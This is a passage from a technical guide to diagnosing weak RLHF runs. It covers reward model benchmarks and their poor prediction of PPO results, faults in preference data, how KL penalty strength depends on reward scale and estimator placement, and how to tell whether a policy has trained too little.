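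### Do benchmark scores predict the result of RL?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts and checks it against actual training. On most of the prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25% and scores aren't comparable with accuracy on pairs of responses. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling.

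The team then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised model that averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. The last two columns of the table use different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu 3 model, matching prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
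| The same, but deliberately bad (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, trained on different prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very poor reward models, some of which had been trained on reversed labels. Among the nine reasonable ones in the top row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy. Policies trained against the three highest-scoring reward models barely improved on the supervised model, even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same pretrained model. One of the three reward models was trained on the same preference data as several of the successful ones, so the data alone can't explain the failure. The gap remained when the team lowered the KL coefficient.

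Those same three reward models were the best of all 17 at best-of-16 sampling, so a reward model can pass the best-of-n test and still be a poor choice for PPO. If best-of-n sampling beats supervised fine-tuning but the policy doesn't, and the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, both that mismatch and the training settings are worth checking. Malik and colleagues don't establish why the mismatch matters. They did find that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, so a reward model built on Llama Instruct may push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the reward model itself.

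Other studies found that benchmarks predict training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks of this kind.

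*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an ordinary run with low reward variance. An 8B judge was very accurate on a fixed test set, but it gave nearly the same reward to all four responses in each of the eight groups examined. A 1.7B judge separated the responses more clearly, and training against it produced the strongest policy. Eight groups is a very small sample, but checking how much rewards vary within each group takes only minutes.

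The 4B judges that Raychev and colleagues compared were one of several cases in which the less accurate judge trained the better policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered directly took the policy to a higher peak in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 126 Elo points across all eight. Accuracy was also a poor way to choose between versions of the same judge. A 4B reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

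These judges only name a winner, so their scores can't be too close together in the usual sense. The problem is more likely to be which of the policy's stories they prefer. The study doesn't establish that reasoning is the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods. The advantage of direct answers may not be real. When another large model compared the best outputs from two of the settings, the policies trained by direct-answer judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference.

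Accuracy still matters when it is very low. In the same study, the policy peaked at 476 Elo when trained against a direct-answer judge with no special training, compared with 961 for the trained version of the judge. A benchmark can rule out a very inaccurate reward model, but it is not much use for choosing among decent ones.

### Faults in the preference data

**Having too few comparisons** is a likely cause if the team has only a few thousand. The benefit of adding more shrinks quickly, so a team that already has 50,000 should look for another fault first.

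**Wrong labels.** Random errors in the labels also bring scores closer together. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, but a fifth of all labels are reversed. Only 74% of the labels then favor the better response, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 between the two scores instead of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The reward model still ranks the two responses correctly, but if all gaps shrink by this much, a policy with the same β will stop at less than a quarter of the KL divergence it would reach with correct labels. With limited data, some pairs will also end up in the wrong order.

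**Overfitting.** *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces overfitting to responses that appear in very few comparisons. In its example, three responses have gold rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. A person would pick the first over the third 73% of the time, so the single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the third. If it does, the loss keeps falling however high the third response's score rises. A policy trained on these scores will eventually always give the third response.

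Stopping after one pass through the data limits the damage because the score has less time to grow. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the labels with the reward model's own predicted probabilities after each pass. The model still learns the right probabilities for comparisons that appear often, but a single odd label loses its influence before it can push a score very far.

A second epoch of training sometimes improves a reward model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models for one, two and three epochs. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the benchmark scores were 60.0, 63.5 and 61.9. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, they fell from 55.6 to 52.9 and then 49.8. Yet PPO with the reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy as good as those trained with the others, so overfitting that shows up on a benchmark may do little harm in PPO.

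**Pairs from other models.** In the main Pythia experiment, replacing half of the pairs from other models with on-policy pairs raised on-policy accuracy from 58.7% to 64.0% and barely lowered off-policy accuracy. Replacing the other half raised on-policy accuracy by only 2 more points and lowered off-policy accuracy by nearly 13. An even mix looks like a sensible starting point, although the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset.

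**Averaging many criteria can shrink the differences between responses' scores.** Some teams grade responses on a list of criteria and average the results. If five criteria are independent and have equal variance, their average has a fifth of that variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on groups of criteria separately, partly to preserve these differences.

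### What the outputs look like

If the reward model ranks responses correctly but scores them too close together, the policy's responses may be hard to tell from the supervised model's. If the ranking is wrong, the text usually changes, but readers don't like it any better. When two responses are about equally good, a small bias toward headings, longer answers or a certain opening can decide which one scores higher, and the policy learns that bias.

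A policy may have improved even if its outputs are uniform in style. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line, but the gold model rated them highly.

A more direct sign is that the reward model's rankings of the policy's own responses look random. You can check this by reading 20 or 30 pairs with the scores hidden, picking the better response in each, and then checking whether it scored higher. Agreement on about half the pairs is a bad sign, though 20 or 30 pairs are too few to distinguish 50% accuracy from 65%.

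Policies also commonly improve on only some types of prompt, because reward models are more accurate on some skills than others. On RewardBench 2, an 8B reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct picked the response that stayed on topic 90.7% of the time, but picked the one that followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", only 44.4% of the time. A policy trained with it might learn to stay on topic while still ignoring such instructions, and the overall win rate could hide that difference.

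### Measuring accuracy and variance before training

Before the RL run, a team can test the reward model on responses from the supervised model, because the reward model will have to score the same kind of responses at the start of the run.

1. Take 500 prompts from the RL training set and draw 10 responses to each from the supervised model, at the temperature used in training.
2. Score all 5,000 responses. Calculate the variance within each prompt, average it over the prompts, and divide by the variance of all 5,000 scores.
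3. Record the average standard deviation of the raw scores within a prompt too, because this and β determine how far the policy will move.
4. For 400 of the prompts, choose two of the 10 responses at random. Comparing the highest-scored with the lowest-scored would make the reward model look better than it is.
5. Have people pick the better response in each pair without seeing the scores. A language model can do this more cheaply if the team has already checked it against people.
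6. Leave out ties, and calculate how often the reward model agrees with the labels.
7. Repeat the calculation on held-out pairs from the preference dataset, and for each main type of prompt.

With 400 decided pairs and an accuracy near 60%, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points. At two minutes per pair, the labelling takes about 13 hours.

Errors in these labels make the reward model look worse than it is. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, then

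$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

A second person can label some of the pairs to estimate ε. If the two people agree 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 84% of the time. A reward model with a measured accuracy of 60% then has a true accuracy of about 65%, and even a perfect reward model would score only about 84%.

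Nobody has established a safe minimum for on-policy accuracy or reward variance. The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained had on-policy accuracies of 55% to 70% and reward variances of 0.31 to 0.76, so an accuracy of 62% is normal. If the margin of error for accuracy includes 50%, you have no good evidence that the reward model can rank the policy's responses. Both measures are most useful for comparing reward models on the same supervised model and the same pairs.

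### Remedies, from cheapest to most expensive

A team can try another reward model. In an afternoon, it can measure the accuracy and variance of a few public reward models and of its own earlier checkpoints. Neither measure reliably predicts which reward model will produce the best policy, so the team can then run a short training job with each of the best two or three and compare the resulting policies.

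**The team can change the prompts or the sampling.** Prompts whose responses all get nearly the same score contribute little to training, so the team can drop them unless they are the ones it most wants to improve. Sampling more responses per prompt makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant probably won't help much. In theory it has the same effect as lowering β, so it lets the policy move further. But Razin and colleagues point out that when variance is low, the estimated gradient may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise too. In their preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the trends. GRPO already does something similar by dividing by each group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 have the same effect as scores of 3, 2 and 1, even if the small differences mean nothing.

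**Retraining on the existing data** takes GPU time but no new labels. The reward model should start from the supervised model or a close relative, and its training prompts should resemble those in the RL run. One and two epochs at a low learning rate are both worth trying. Malik and colleagues found that, for every base model they tried, combining two preference datasets gave better average scores than using either alone.

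**Collecting on-policy comparisons** addresses poor ranking most directly, and in the main Pythia experiment it also raised reward variance. Labelling 10,000 pairs at two minutes each takes about 330 hours. A language model can label them for much less money, but the reward model will then learn the language model's biases. The comparisons will also become less representative as training changes the policy's responses.

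**A larger reward model can produce a stronger policy.** In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a 4B policy peaked 231 Elo points higher when trained against a 14B direct-answer judge than against a 4B judge. But the larger model needs more memory, slows every training step, and will still learn any faults in its preference data.

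## When the KL penalty is too large

A KL penalty that is too large keeps the policy so close to the supervised model that even an accurate reward model can't improve it much. The fix is to lower the KL coefficient (β) and train again, but β is hard to judge from its value alone. A β of 0.05 can constrain the policy loosely in one setup and tightly in another, depending on the scale of the rewards, the length of the responses and how the code computes the penalty.

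### Signs in the logs and outputs

When the penalty is too large, the KL divergence rises during the first updates and then settles close to zero, for example at 0.02 nats, while the learning rate is still high. The raw score rises a little over the same updates and then stays flat. (If the KL is still rising when the run ends, the policy probably needed more training.)

The early rise happens because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The KL divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and the first updates follow the reward alone. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the penalty's gradient grows until it cancels the reward's gradient and the policy stops changing.

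Many of the policy's responses will also match the supervised model's almost word for word under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A divergence of 0.02 nats spread evenly over a 50-token response is 0.0004 nats per token. That is enough to raise a token's probability from 50% to 51.4%, so the most probable token changes only where two tokens were nearly tied.

One way to check whether the penalty has kept the policy too close to the supervised model is to generate greedy responses from both for about 200 held-out prompts and count the exact matches. Long responses match less often, because one changed token can alter everything after it. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, 78% of 50-token responses will be identical but only 8% of 500-token ones. For long answers, comparing only the first 50 tokens works better. Running the supervised model twice gives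 a baseline, since small numerical differences on a GPU can flip a near-tie between tokens even when the weights are the same.

### β means nothing without the reward scale

In the Gaussian model, the KL divergence settles at σ²/(2β²) nats, where σ is the spread of scores within a prompt, so it depends only on the ratio of σ to β. The table shows the KL divergence for a reward model with σ = 0.3. The win rates assume that the reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly.

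| β | σ/β | KL divergence at the optimum | Rise in raw score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 nats | 0.06 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 nats | 0.3 | 66% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 2 nats | 0.6 | 80% |

With β at 1.5, the policy improves, but detecting the gain reliably would take about 2,000 prompts. If β were 0.05, the optimum would be 18 nats away, and the run might well end before the policy reached it.

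A reward model with a spread of 1.5 would turn the middle row's 0.5 nats into 12.5. Replacing the reward model can therefore greatly change how strongly the penalty constrains the policy, even if β stays at 0.3.

Solving the formula for β gives a starting value for a chosen KL divergence $K$:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2K}}$$

For a spread of 0.3 and a target of 5 nats, the formula gives a β of about 0.095. Halving β also tests the diagnosis, because by the same formula the KL divergence should settle at roughly four times its old value. If the KL hardly changes, the penalty isn't what holds the policy back.

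### How normalising rewards changes the penalty

Many training setups divide the rewards by their standard deviation, which changes σ and therefore the effective penalty. Suppose the spread within a prompt is 0.3, β is 0.3, and the scores of the whole batch have a standard deviation of 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 raises the spread within a prompt to 0.5, which loosens the effective penalty and moves the optimum from 0.5 to 1.4 nats. If some prompts score much higher than others and the standard deviation of the batch is 3, the spread falls to 0.1, which tightens the effective penalty and moves the optimum to 0.06 nats.

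It also matters whether the code normalises before or after subtracting the KL penalty. If it subtracts the penalty from the reward first, normalisation scales both by the same amount, and the balance β sets between them stays the same. PPO's usual normalisation of advantages works this way, because the advantages already include the penalty. If the code normalises the reward model's scores first, only the scores are rescaled, so the same β makes the penalty stronger or weaker relative to them.

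GRPO usually divides the rewards, but not the KL penalty, by each group's standard deviation, so the scaled rewards have a standard deviation of about 1 for every prompt. With β at 0.3, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then 5.6 nats, even if the raw scores barely differed.

### Long responses pay more

The KL penalty adds up over the tokens of a response, but the reward model gives one score per response, regardless of length. If a policy differs from the reference model by 0.02 nats per token and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for a 50-token summary and 1.0 for a 1,000-token answer. If the scores have a spread of 0.3, the summary's penalty is minor, but the answer's penalty is larger than almost any gain in score. A β that worked for short summaries can therefore be far too large for long answers.

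Summing the KL penalty over tokens can also push the policy towards shorter responses, because stopping early avoids the penalty on the remaining tokens. Shrinking responses and a flat score are consistent with an excessive penalty, though a reward model that gives short answers higher scores would have the same effect.

Some code divides the penalty by the number of tokens to remove this effect. For a 500-token response, this is equivalent to dividing β by 500. If the code divides the whole objective, including the reward, by the number of tokens, the balance between reward and penalty doesn't change.

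### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

There are two common ways to estimate the KL divergence from the policy's own responses, and both use the ratio of the reference model's probability for a token to the policy's:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}, \qquad k1_t = -\ln r_t, \qquad k3_t = r_t - 1 - \ln r_t$$

In the two-response example, the reference model gives A and B 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%. If the policy writes A, k1 is 0.59 and k3 is 0.14. If it writes B, k1 is −1.61 and k3 is 2.39. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.37, the true KL divergence. In practice k3 usually varies less from sample to sample, which is why many developers prefer it.

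The estimate can enter training in two places. Early RLHF systems subtracted it from the reward, so that responses with a large log ratio counted as worse outcomes. GRPO made it common to add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly. The two are not interchangeable, because the probability of writing a response also depends on the policy's parameters. The full gradient of the average estimate $k$ has two terms:

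$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)]$$

Code with the penalty in the loss computes only the first term, and code with the penalty in the reward computes only the second. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences for a policy that trains on its own fresh responses. For k1, the first term averages to zero, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty. For k3, both terms matter, so neither placement alone is correct.

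The next table shows the size of the error in two cases, each with two responses. It gives the penalty's gradient with respect to response A's logit, calculated from the formulas. A positive gradient means that training lowers A's probability, back towards the reference model's.

| Estimator and placement | A rises from 50% to 90% | A rises from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.20 | 1.15 |
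| k1 in the reward | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 | 0.66 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.49 |

With k3 in the loss, the penalty is twice as strong as intended in the first case and less than half as strong in the second. This is because its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence at each token, which averages over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's. The penalty is therefore strong when the policy abandons something the reference model often writes, and weaker when the policy makes a rare response common.

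With k3 in the reward, the negative number means that the penalty pushes the policy further away from the reference model.

### What the estimators did in training

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with RLOO at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reward was an automatic check of the final answer. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value of β. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, and the stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts.

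The other two combinations trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at a β of 0.05, it scored an average of 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. These are relative gains, so a 6% gain would turn an accuracy of 50% into 53%. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%).

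Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the incorrect gradient, but they say their measurements of entropy and KL divergence don't directly explain it. Some of it may come from the strength of the penalty. Accuracy fell as β rose, and k3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model, as measured by forward KL divergence. Comparing runs at the same β may therefore have partly compared a tighter penalty with a looser one. However, a Qwen model trained with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, did best on the science tests, and this supports their explanation.

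None of these experiments used a learned reward model, so they don't show how much the choice of estimator affects RLHF. But the gradient formulas don't depend on the source of the reward, so putting k1 in the loss is equivalent to having no penalty in RLHF too. A team that raises β tenfold and sees no change in the KL divergence should check whether its loss uses k1.

### Clipping the log ratio

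Some implementations also clip the log ratio of each response to a range from −c to c, so that a few extreme responses can't dominate the estimate. If 99% of responses have a log ratio of 2 and 1% have a log ratio of 40, the KL divergence is 2.38 nats, but an estimate from a batch of 64 responses has a standard error of about 0.47. With c at 5, the standard error falls to 0.04, but the average estimate falls to 2.03, which is about 15% too low.

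Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse this trade-off for an evaluation with $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each. They derive an upper limit on the gap between the measured objective and the true one. A larger c increases the part of the limit that comes from sampling noise, which shrinks with more data. A smaller c increases the bias, which remains however much data the team collects. The limit is lowest when the share of responses beyond the clipping range is

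$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)$$

where δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails to hold. With δ at 0.05 and four responses per prompt, the rule clips 20% of responses for 500 prompts and 4% for 10,000. For a batch of 64 prompts, it clips more than half.

The rule is based on theory, but Tang and colleagues call it a practical heuristic when the threshold and the estimate come from the same sample. It minimises a worst-case limit for rewards between 0 and 1, which is one reason the clipped shares look so high. These are reasons to be cautious about using it to clip half of a team's training batches.

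Clipping also weakens the penalty where the policy has drifted furthest. With β = 0.05, a response with a log ratio of 40 should receive a penalty of 2.0, but clipping the log ratio at c = 5 reduces it to 0.25. If the reward model overrates that response by 1 point, the error now outweighs the penalty, and the policy earns more reward by producing the response more often. Clipping is therefore an unlikely cause of a policy that barely changes during training. But it can make the logged KL divergence smaller than the real one, and a team relying on the log may wrongly conclude that the penalty is too large.

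### Why the same β behaves differently in two libraries

A β copied from a published run is useful only if the other code does the same things in the same order. Before reusing one, check:

- whether the code normalises the reward model's scores, and whether it does so before or after adding the penalty
- whether it sums or averages the penalty over tokens
- which estimator it uses, and whether the estimate goes into the reward or the loss
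- whether it clips the log ratio
- whether it ever replaces the reference model with a newer copy of the policy, after which the KL divergence starts again from zero.

Shah and colleagues list the settings that place the k1 KL estimate in the reward. In VeRL, `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward` is true and `algorithm.kl_penalty` is `kl`. In SkyRL, `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward` is true and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type` is `k1`. In OpenRLHF, `use_kl_loss` is off and `kl_estimator` is `k1`.

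The most reliable way to compare two setups is by the KL divergence their policies reach. Averaging the unclipped log ratios of a few hundred whole responses from each policy, without dividing by length, measures this divergence. If one run reaches 6 nats and the other 0.05, the second has the tighter penalty or the slower training, regardless of the settings in their configuration files.

### Aiming at a KL target

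Another option is to choose the KL divergence and let the code adjust β. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues described a simple controller for this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on RLHF for language models. After each batch, the code measures the relative error, limits it to 20% in either direction, and changes β by a tenth of the result:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

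If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 3, the error is −50%. The code limits this to −20%, so β falls by 2%. At 6.6 nats, the error is +10%, so β rises by 1%.

The main advantage of using a controller to adjust β is that you don't need to know the reward scale in advance. If a new reward model's scores are five times as large, the controller should end up with a β about five times as large and a similar KL divergence.

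The controller adjusts β slowly, however. In the earlier example with a spread of 0.3, a run that starts with β at 1.5 and has a target of 2 nats needs to lower β to 0.15. At 2% per update, this takes at least 114 updates, more than half of a 200-update run. The controller can also lower β too far when the starting value was about right. The KL divergence begins at zero, so the controller keeps lowering β until the policy gets near the target. If that takes 100 updates, β falls to 13% of its starting value, and the policy may overshoot the target before β recovers.

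A controller can also hide a weak reward model. If the scores hardly differ, a fixed β leaves the policy near the supervised model, which at least does no harm. A controller keeps lowering β until the policy reaches the target KL, even if much of the movement comes from noise. If the target is too low, perhaps because someone entered a per-token figure where the code expects a per-response one, the controller will raise β and keep the policy close to the supervised model. Logs should therefore include β as well as the KL divergence. If β keeps rising while the KL stays close to zero, the target is probably too low.

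A fixed β is easier to interpret, and it is usually adequate if the team has measured the spread of scores. A controller that adjusts β is more useful when the reward model changes often.

### How much does a smaller penalty help?

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO with the paper's own algorithm, KLQ, at different KL coefficients. KLQ learns to predict the value of each token and derives the policy from those predictions. The researchers trained Pythia-1B policies to summarise Reddit posts and to answer in dialogues, using 75,000 responses per run. They then plotted each policy's final score on held-out prompts against its KL divergence from the supervised model.

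The two algorithms reached similar scores at similar KL divergences. In theory, the score should keep rising as β falls and the policy moves further, but the curves went up and down, even after smoothing. Brown and colleagues attributed most of this to training noise, and they couldn't run many repeats. One run at each of two similar β values can therefore easily rank them in the wrong order. It is better to change β by a factor of three or more and to repeat the runs that matter with another seed. In the Gaussian model, a change of that size moves the optimum at least ninefold.

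The study also doesn't show which β gives the best responses. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare KLQ's responses with PPO's, but not with the supervised model's. It preferred KLQ's more often at every coefficient, even though the two methods had similar scores and KL divergences, so policies that are similar on both measures may still differ in quality. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, so its margin of error is about 17 percentage points.

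Experiments that removed the reference model altogether show the risk of going too far. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation task with RLOO and a learned reward model. In one set of runs they used the ordinary penalty with β at 0.05. In the other, they replaced it with a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied:

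$$r_\theta(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\ln\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The reference model doesn't appear in the formula.

| Model size | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable, better than the supervised model |
| 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimised | Overoptimised, no better than the supervised model |
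| 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable |

Çağatan and Akgün tried bonus sizes from 0.01 to 0.5. At 2.8B, all six failed, even with the learning rate halved again. Tightening PPO's limit on each update from 20% to 0.01% didn't help either.

They attribute this to the entropy bonus not pulling the policy back. When a policy drifts away from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pushes it back. The entropy bonus grows whenever the policy's responses become less probable, including when they turn into strange text. As a check, they reversed the sign of the bonus. This prevented overoptimisation at 1B, where a coefficient of 0.05 worked about as well as the KL penalty, but no coefficient gave a stable improvement at 2.8B.

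In the well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew quickly at first and then kept rising slowly. An excessive penalty produces a similar curve at a much lower level, so you can't tell from the shape alone whether β is right. The right level also varied with model size. At 6.9B, the penalised run was stable at only a small KL divergence. At 2.8B, unpenalised policies collapsed at KL divergences that did not immediately harm the 1B and 6.9B models.

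At the lower learning rate, however, a 1B run with the bonus set to zero, and so with no regularisation term, did about as well as the runs with the bonus. Small updates can evidently substitute for a penalty in a short run, as stopping early can. But Çağatan and Akgün used only one seed per setting, so the odd behaviour of the 2.8B model could be partly bad luck.

### Why some training uses no penalty at all

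People training on automatically checkable rewards often set β to zero, and RLHF teams sometimes copy that setting along with the code. The setting makes sense for checkable rewards. A checker that compares a final answer with the known solution is as reliable on unusual responses as on familiar ones, so the policy doesn't need to stay near text that a reward model was trained on. Learning to reason at length may require the policy to move far from its starting point, which a penalty summed over thousands of tokens would discourage. Leaving out the reference model also saves memory. Yu, Zhang and colleagues cited both freedom to explore and memory savings when they dropped the penalty from DAPO, their 2025 training recipe.

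Results with checkable rewards mostly support leaving out the KL penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best. The exception was asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from responses that an older version of itself wrote. Training on an arithmetic puzzle with responses up to 5, 10 or 20 versions out of date was unstable without a penalty. A β of only 0.005 stabilised it, provided the code used k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

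A learned reward model is a different case because its errors matter more as the policy moves away from the responses it was trained on. Tang and colleagues give an upper limit on the difference between the average predicted reward and the average true reward:

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\text{RMS error of the reward model on its training distribution}$$

The quantity χ² is another measure of how far the policy's responses have moved from that distribution. If the reward model learned from the reference model's responses, and the scores follow the Gaussian model used earlier, the first factor equals exp(KL). With a reward model error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.08 at 0.5 nats and 0.37 at 2 nats. At 3 nats it reaches 1, the whole length of the scale, so it no longer rules out any error.

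The real error is usually far smaller than this worst case, and many policies have improved at distances well beyond 3 nats. A perfect checker has zero error, so the formula gives zero whatever the factor. But with a learned reward model, setting β to zero removes one of the main limits on how far the model's errors can move the policy, so the learning rate, the length of the run and the evaluation of checkpoints have to limit this instead.

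## When the policy has trained too little

A run can also fail because it ended too soon. The reward model may be good enough and the KL penalty loose enough, but the policy hasn't yet moved far from the supervised model. The usual remedy is to train for longer or with larger updates. Before doing either, it helps to work out how much training the policy has had, and the step count alone is a poor measure of that.

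### Converting between episodes, batches and steps

An episode is one response that the policy writes and the reward model scores. A batch is the set of episodes collected before the policy changes, and an optimiser step is one change to the weights. Many setups pass over each batch several times, and some also split it into minibatches, with one optimiser step for each:

$$\text{optimiser steps} = \frac{\text{episodes}}{\text{batch size}} \times \text{passes} \times \text{minibatches per pass}$$

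Huang and colleagues trained for 1,000,000 episodes in batches of 512, with four passes over each batch and no further splitting. That makes 1,953 batches and 7,812 optimiser steps. They had 116,722 Reddit posts, so each post came up about 8.6 times. Depending on what its author counts, a paper could describe this run as 2,000 steps, 8,000 steps or 9 epochs. (In PPO code, "epochs" can also mean the four passes over a batch.)

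Using more GPUs also reduces the number of optimiser steps for a given number of episodes, because TRL multiplies the responses per GPU by the number of GPUs to get the batch size. Hugging Face starts its PPO page with a short command for checking that the trainer runs. It uses 10,000 episodes, 64 responses per GPU and one pass over each batch, which makes 157 optimiser steps on one GPU and 20 on eight. The command for its successful 1B summarisation run uses 1,000,000 episodes. A team that puts its own models into the short command will probably get a policy that has hardly changed.

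The learning rate is roughly the most that one step can change a weight, because AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient. The sum of the learning rates over a run is therefore a rough limit on how far any weight can move. Huang and colleagues started at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and lowered the rate linearly to zero, so their limit was 7,812 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ / 2, or about 0.012. A run of 2,000 steps at a constant 10⁻⁷ has about a quarter as many steps, but its limit is 0.0002, about a sixtieth of theirs.

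A larger batch doesn't raise this limit, but it averages out more of the noise in the gradient, so successive steps point in similar directions more often and cancel each other less.

### Still moving, or settled?

In a run that was too short, the raw score and the KL divergence are usually still climbing at the end. A learning rate that falls to zero can flatten both curves even when the run was too short. Checking the KL divergence partway through is one way to tell whether the learning rate caused the flattening. If every step pushes in the same direction, the policy's distance from its starting point grows with the sum of the learning rates, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that distance. The table gives the KL divergence of such a run as a share of its final value.

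| Share of steps completed | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling linearly to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 50% | 25% | 56% |
| 75% | 56% | 88% |

Real runs are less regular, but a settled run still looks very different from an unfinished one. If the KL divergence reached 95% of its final value by the halfway point, when the learning rate was still half its starting value, something other than the learning-rate schedule stopped the policy from moving much further. If it reached only 55%, the policy was probably still moving when training ended.

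The outputs also differ. After too little training, the policy tends to have improved on a few prompts and stayed the same on the rest, because it learns fastest where it already writes good responses fairly often. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response, each with its own logit. With exact gradients, raising the good response's probability to 50% takes about 30 times as long from 1% as from 30%. Sampling makes this worse because, at 1%, four samples contain the good response only 4% of the time, so the policy learns nothing about that prompt from most batches.

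Comparing greedy responses at several checkpoints shows whether the policy is still changing. If it is, the number of responses identical to the supervised model's keeps falling, whereas in a settled run it stays about the same. It also helps to calculate the win rate on only the changed responses. Suppose 350 of 500 responses are identical, and the policy wins 90 of the other comparisons and loses 60. The overall win rate is only 53%, counting each identical response as half a win, but the win rate on the changed responses is 60%, which is significantly above 50%. More training could plausibly extend that gain to other prompts.

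The most direct test is to continue the run from its last checkpoint for another quarter of the original steps, at a constant learning rate of about half the starting value. If the score and KL divergence start climbing again, the learning rate schedule caused the plateau. Unless you supply a reference model, TRL uses a copy of the current policy, and the KL divergence will start again from zero. You therefore need to supply the supervised model as the reference. You also need to carry over the trained value model.

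### A value model that can't yet predict the reward

Two runs with the same number of steps and the same learning rate can progress at very different speeds. With PPO, one possible reason is that the value model's predictions are poor early in training. The advantages are computed from those predictions, so they are poor too, and the policy's first updates may be wasted or harmful.

PPO code commonly starts the value model as a copy of the reward model. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) explain that this can go wrong because the reward model learns to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When these scores are used as predictions, they rise steadily over a response, so each new token appears better than predicted.

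The size of the bias follows from PPO's formula for the advantage of token $t$:

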